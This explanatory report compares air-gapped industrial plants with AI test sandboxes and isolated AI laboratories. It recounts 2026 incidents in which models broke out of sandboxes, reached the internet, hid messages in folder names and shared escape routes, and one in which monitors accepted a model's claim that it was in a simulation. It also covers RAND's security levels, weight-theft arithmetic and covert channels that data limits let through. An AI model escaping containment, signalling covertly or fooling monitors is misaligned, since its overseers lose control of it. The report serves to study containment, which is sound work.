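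Removing the package service was a bigger change than repairing it again would have been. A sandbox has to send a request to get a package, so even a flawless service allows some outward traffic, and the models had shown that they could hide messages in something as small as a folder name. Without the service, researchers have to load software in advance, much as staff carry updates into a plant behind a data diode. They then have to predict what a model will need, and a wrong guess can make another task impossible.

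The main drawback was lost time. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some of its own for two weeks. The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run and said the work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company has published a figure, so the cost is difficult to compare with that of isolation in a power plant. But the leading developers compete closely, and a delay of a few weeks may matter more to them than the expense of the equipment.

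### Have the restrictions lasted?

The test environments lasted through the autumn of 2026, and both companies tightened them, though OpenAI needed two attempts. In September an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access, so OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its models.

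OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new arrangement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, listed escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the models' findings. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These results show that the boundary still had flaws, though finding them in a deliberate search is much better than finding them after a break-in. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still gave sandboxed containment as the company's approach during research.

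Two months is too short a time to tell whether the isolation will erode. If the chance of a new link were 5 per cent a year, the invented figure used earlier for industrial plants, the chance of seeing no new link in two months would be more than 99 per cent. The pressure to connect is probably greater at an AI company, but factories and utilities took years to connect, and people remember an embarrassing incident best soon after it happens.

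Any erosion is likely to begin with exceptions. OpenAI's August plan allowed access to live web pages for less risky research, through a controlled service and case by case. Anthropic's rules for partners allow internet access for tests that need it, if the company and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. The AI Security Institute resumed most of its testing around 1 October with tighter controls on internet access. The Defense Department made similar exceptions for disc writing on SIPRNet.

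A serious argument for these exceptions is that real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do in their hands, and the developer might release the model with too little protection. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that developers and security companies were reconsidering their methods by late August. Testers can instead imitate useful websites inside the sandbox, which is safer but takes work and will always leave something out.

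### Were these cases of erosion or breach?

The closest precedent for the incident at Irregular is Davis-Besse's overlooked line, since two organisations shared responsibility for a connection and neither checked it. The incident has little in common with erosion. The published accounts don't describe anyone gradually adding links to a sealed environment for convenience, and the isolation may never have been in place. The models' attacks count as a breach because the owners did not intend to let them through, but the models needed no skill to get out. Like McGurk's assessments of industrial plants, the case is better evidence of how reliable owners' assurances are than of how strong the barriers are.

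OpenAI's case has elements of both erosion and breach. The company opened a conduit because its sandboxes were less useful without one, which is the usual motive for erosion, although it built the service into the design instead of adding it later. The models then exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker knew about, which is a clear breach. Restarting the tests after the July outage also resembles what operators of connected plants do, because work had stopped, the fault seemed to be fixed, and nobody wanted to wait.

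None of these environments had an air gap, so the incidents aren't evidence of how well one would hold. Cutting every network link would have closed the routes that the models used. But that is harder than it sounds, because a sandbox usually contains only the computer that the model operates, and the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic's rules therefore allow a partner's sandbox one outside connection, to the system that passes messages between the sandbox and the model. A partner could do without this connection only by keeping a copy of the model weights, which would give thieves another place to steal them from.

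### When the system inside looks for the way out

The people who attacked Natanz had to get something in from outside the boundary, but a model in a sandbox starts inside it, which changes several of the conditions that made air gaps hard to cross.

| | Outside attacker at Natanz | Model inside OpenAI's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the boundary | Needed a courier or infected contractors | Started there |
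| Feedback | Almost none once the code was inside the plant | Saw the result of each attempt at once |
| Number of attempts | A few versions over several years | Many runs, which shared what they learned |
| What the owner could observe | Very little | A record of the model's actions and written reasoning |
| What the owner could change | The plant's defences | The defences and the model's training |

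The number of attempts matters most. At an illustrative rate of one escape per 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 1 per cent over 100 runs and 63 per cent over 10,000. The message board increased the risk, because once one model had found a route, the others could use it. The obscurity of a flaw may therefore be a poor basis for containment, even if any one attacker is unlikely to find it.

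Isolation can also create the motive for a breach. When an owner cuts a link that staff rely on, some of them look for a way around it, as the soldiers who carried drives between networks did. The models at OpenAI did the same because their tasks needed files they could not reach. A developer can reduce this pressure by removing impossible tasks, but a plant defending itself against a foreign government has no equivalent option. Some pressure will remain, because a test of the best models has to include problems that nobody is sure the models can solve.

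These models were trying to finish their tasks rather than to escape. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had other goals or tried to hide evidence, and OpenAI's models conspicuously crashed the service they depended on. A system trying to leave unnoticed would presumably be less conspicuous, so these incidents give little indication of how often its owner would catch it.

The owner's best advantage is the record of what the model writes as it works (the table's fourth row). A developer can read much of this record and stop the model partway through, whereas Iran's engineers could not read the attackers' plans. In these cases the developers mostly did not use this advantage. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests concerned, and Anthropic usually read a sample afterwards. Reading the reasoning is also not always enough. When Anthropic ran its new monitors for sabotage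 and recklessness on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its argument that it was in a simulation. A separate monitor, which can block actions as they happen, caught the incident reliably.

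## Running advanced AI on isolated networks: classified deployments and laboratory plans

In the 2026 tests, the sandbox held only the computer the model operated, while the model itself ran elsewhere. A stricter arrangement puts the model inside the boundary too, on a network with no link to the internet. American agencies began doing this in 2024, and some AI companies are considering it for their most advanced systems. A model can run this way because everything it has learned in training is in its weights. It needs a connection to look up today's news, but not to read files, answer questions or write code.

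### Secret clouds and the first isolated model

US intelligence agencies already had access to computers that could host an advanced AI model. In 2014 Amazon opened a cloud region, a group of data centres that it runs and rents out, for the CIA's top-secret work. It opened another for Secret material in 2017, and Microsoft opened its own top-secret region in 2021. These regions offer many of the companies' commercial services on separate networks that only approved users can reach.

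In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024) reports in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model once the agencies had tested and accredited it. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Microsoft calls the cloud air-gapped, though the cloud's network may connect sites over shared encrypted lines, as SIPRNet does.

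Anthropic announced versions of Claude for classified work in June 2025, and the Pentagon came to depend on them. The two then fell out because Anthropic wanted to bar certain uses in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, since the leading company can change every month.

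A model is a file, so bringing one into an isolated network is much like bringing a software update into a power station. Staff can carry it in on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold 2 terabytes, or send it in through a cross-domain solution. They can check that the file matches the one the developer sent, but they can't tell from the numbers in it how the model will behave. They have to test it, which takes longer than the delivery.

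Agencies can reduce these deliveries by retraining a model after it arrives. Microsoft's 2024 model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them. By June 2026 Palantir, a software company that supplies the US military, was offering agencies open models, whose weights anyone can download, to run and retrain on air-gapped systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), which relies on the companies' own statements, reports that an agency can retrain the models using its own data and feedback from live operations. But a model that has learned from one user's secrets might reveal them to another user who isn't cleared to see them, a risk that Microsoft's static model avoided.

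### What the users give up

People on an isolated network lose live web search and any tool that runs on an outside company's computers. They also tend to get new models late. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public more than a year before the intelligence agencies received their version. Isolation is only part of the reason, since approval is slow on connected military systems too. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified military work only after months of security testing. If testing took six months and developers released a better model every three, military users would always be about two models behind.

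One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, could not run agents, connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, and the limits can't be due to an air gap because the platform is unclassified. But the missing features would all connect the model to other systems, which suggests that users will press for such connections on classified networks too.

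Many of those connections don't need to cross the boundary. An agency can link a model to email, files and other software on the same classified network, and lose only the outside web. Models already work inside Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and identifying targets. None of these accounts describes anyone linking a classified model to the internet for convenience, although the government could keep such a link secret.

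### Isolation meant to protect secrets

The agencies isolated these models to stop information getting out, and nobody presented the isolation as protection against the models themselves. Microsoft's executive said that a static model would stay "clean" and not absorb secrets.

Isolation does give outside systems some protection, because a model on an isolated network can't break into a company's website as the models in the 2026 tests did. But the systems that a badly behaved model could damage most may be on the same network. A model inside Maven works with intelligence that soldiers use to choose targets, and cutting the internet link doesn't protect them from a wrong answer. Thousands of people may also read a model's output, run the code it writes and carry its conclusions elsewhere.

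Isolation can make a model harder to supervise. The developer presumably can't read what its model writes on a classified network, so the agency using it has to notice problems itself, and any correction has to go through the same slow approval as a new model. By comparison, a developer can study its public models and correct them within days.

### RAND's five security levels

Model weights are an AI company's most valuable secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on interviews with more than 30 experts. SL1 should stop amateurs, while SL5, the highest, should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

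Limits on outgoing data begin at SL3. One option at that level lets researchers run any code on the weights but caps each person's output at about a gigabyte a month. At SL4 the cap covers every network connection out of where the weights are stored, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests limiting the total to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year.

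SL5 would put training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, on a completely isolated network. Several people would have to approve anything that left, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave in total, including on drives and paper. If the system broke down, staff could not repair it by plugging in an outside device.

A model that serves the public can't run on such a network. For public models, RAND proposes tamper-proof devices that would run the model but could not output its weights, based on the hardware that banks and others use to guard encryption keys. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still described similar hardware as something that could protect weights in future.

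RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued over the data limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

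### A draft standard for an isolated laboratory

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been turning the highest level into a detailed design, with advice from security staff at several AI companies. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has two boundaries, one inside the other. Researchers work on the outer network, which has no connection to outside networks. Within it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the computers that train and run them. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave.

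The outer network may join several sites, including ordinary city offices, over encrypted lines. The draft calls this network air-gapped, though it is closer to SIPRNet than to a sealed room. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each line, so that a flaw in one should not expose the traffic. The task force still lists as an open question whether any long-distance line can be secure against a capable state.

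A good deal would still cross the two boundaries:

- **Training data** would come in from outside. Automatic checks and human reviewers would screen it for material designed to corrupt a model, but the draft concedes that current methods can't reliably catch sophisticated attempts.
- **Code** would enter an enclave only after testing and a digital signature.
- **Answers and results** would leave the enclave for the outer network. To save capacity, the company could remove the model's written reasoning first, or let the model send out only a plan for less capable models to carry out.
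- **Large files** that exceeded the limit would travel between sites on encrypted drives.

Removing the reasoning reduces the amount of data, but it would also take away a record that monitors could use to catch misbehaviour, unless the monitors ran inside the enclave.

The draft treats a misaligned AI as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Its defences against foreign states are expected to cover much of this threat, but it does not yet include any designed specifically for a misaligned AI. Guillotine, a proposal whose abstract appears in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025), is instead designed to confine a dangerous AI. It would use specially designed hardware and software, backed by devices that could physically disconnect the network cables or even flood the data centre.

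### Estimates of time and cost

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This timeline is consistent with RAND's 2024 view, reported by SecurityWeek, that the necessary measures could take five years. Much of that time is needed for secure buildings and new chip designs, which a company can't add at short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

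Full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to a plan published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Under the plan, the government would own the sites and build small pilots first. The pilots would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch, making them cheaper while still revealing many of the practical problems.

Finding staff may be harder than providing buildings. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-leader, warned that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many essential engineers are not US citizens, and that few want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also thought that dividing information strictly between teams, as secret government programmes do, would slow research too much.

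Companies have started with smaller steps. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had preliminary limits on outbound data in place. In 2026 it made isolated operation a long-range research project, though it was at first sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. On 19 October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real work in it to measure the loss of productivity. It had put less effort into physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". If Anthropic publishes the productivity results, they will be better evidence than any of these estimates.

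### How long would it take to steal the weights?

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and hardware lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the network. A thief who used the whole allowance every day would need about five and a half years to take the weights, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. This assumes that the limit covers every way out, including drives, and that the thief needs the complete file.

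The second assumption is too favorable to the defender. A copy compressed by storing each number less precisely can still work well, and for some models, a part alone might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is a tenth of the full size or less. The table applies this to the same 2-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Allowance per year | Full 2-terabyte file | Copy one-tenth the size |
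|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 365 gigabytes | 5.5 years | 200 days |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5 per cent a year | 100 gigabytes | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL5 maximum, 50 gigabytes a month | 600 gigabytes | 3.3 years | 4 months |

For a model of this size, the SL5 maximum is looser than the SL4 example because RAND set it as a fixed amount rather than a share of the weights. An SL5 network must meet both limits, and each transfer also needs approval. Four months is still short enough that a company should not rely on the 50-gigabyte figure alone.

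In practice a thief would also have to share the allowance with other users. If researchers' ordinary work filled 90 per cent of it, the thief would need ten times as long or would have to interrupt that work, which somebody would notice. The limit works just as well against a model trying to copy itself out, because its weights are just as large.

### What a data limit lets through

A limit on volume does almost nothing to stop short messages. A message of 1,000 characters takes up about a millionth of a gigabyte, so a million such messages would fit within the daily allowance in the example. Just one could contain a password, an instruction to an accomplice or the location of a flaw in another system.

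Isolating a network also does little to protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some of the methods behind better AI systems in a brief conversation or by letting someone else see a screen. A rival that learned such a method would still have to train its own model, but could save years of research.

Harmful advice from a model on an isolated network would leave through the approved route. If the model recommended a flawed design for a power station's control software, the recommendation would fit on a page, and a member of staff would willingly take it out of the building. The same problem arises with Alice, who builds an isolated AI's inventions without fully understanding them.

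The most important output of an isolated laboratory may be its next model. If AI systems inside the laboratory do much of the research, they could influence how that model behaves, and the company would then take it out and sell it. The data limit would not stop this because managers would have approved the transfer of the whole file, so only tests of the new model could catch the AI systems' influence.

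Thiergart thinks that no design could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find something better. The data limit is a fairly good example, because it can delay a model's attempt to copy itself even if it can't stop the model from influencing people.

### Selling a model or keeping it for research

How much an AI company loses by isolating a model depends mostly on who uses it.

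| | Model sold to millions | Model used only for internal research |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Customers' questions and documents, all day | Code and data that staff have checked |
| What goes out | An answer to every customer | Summaries, results and finished models |
| Tools it needs | Customers' email, files and websites | Software and computers inside the network |
| Cost of an interruption | Lost sales and angry customers | Delayed research |

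The 1-gigabyte daily limit in the example would be more than enough for a thousand researchers but too low for millions of customers. At about six characters a word, 1 gigabyte is nearly 170 million words, so each researcher could take about 170,000 words out of the network every day, far more than they could read. But if 10 million customers each received 1,000 words a day, their answers would total 60 gigabytes. A limit that high would also let a thief take out 2 terabytes in about a month, though only by using the whole limit and blocking every customer's answers.

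Isolation would therefore remove most of what customers pay for in a public model, but would mainly make a research model less convenient to use. Thiergart and colleagues expect this difference to matter more over time. They argue that once AI systems can automate AI research, the value of a company's best model will increasingly come from research inside the company rather than from sales. If so, a company could isolate its strongest model and sell weaker ones. It could also give staff on the isolated network an AI assistant, so they would miss outside services less than factory engineers did.

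Research on an isolated network would still need outside material, such as new papers, software packages and training data. Staff would have to load it in advance, as OpenAI's researchers now do with software.

The arrangement also stops working if the company sells the same model. The weights must then run on computers that serve customers, and a thief can attack those instead. RAND argues more generally that strong protection for one copy is of little use if a less secure copy exists. In 2025 Thiergart did not know whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5.

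### Few sites, high stakes and competing companies

Advanced AI should be easier to isolate than utilities were, because there are far fewer sites. Having few sites also helped with isolating nuclear plants. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, in a small number of very large data centres, and an inspector could visit all of them. The companies are also building new sites all the time and can plan for isolation from the start, whereas many utilities had to work with decades-old equipment.

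The owner of an AI model also has more at stake than a water company with a hacked pump, which mostly has to answer to its customers. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a rival that obtains the weights gets the benefit of that spending for free.

But companies find it hard to judge how likely such a theft is. According to the same report, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly, but the best-known leaks involved people the developer had given the files to. So a security chief who asks for billions of dollars and slower research cannot cite a well-known theft. As with classified networks, though, a theft might never become public.

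Competition makes isolation harder. A water company usually has no rival in its area, so it can accept slower work without losing customers. IFP argues that an AI company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its competitors do not, and that it bears only part of the harm if its security fails. A flaw that a foreign state hid in a model for use in a future war, for example, would not affect the company's peacetime profits. Governments face similar pressure. In 2024 a CIA official told a conference that the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence would win the race, and that she wanted that country to be the United States.

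The small number of companies could help with this too, because a rule that slowed them all equally would remove much of the disadvantage of isolating first. The rule would not apply to foreign competitors, so the companies could still object that it helps those rivals. That objection is weaker if the rivals progress partly by stealing, since isolation would slow them as well.
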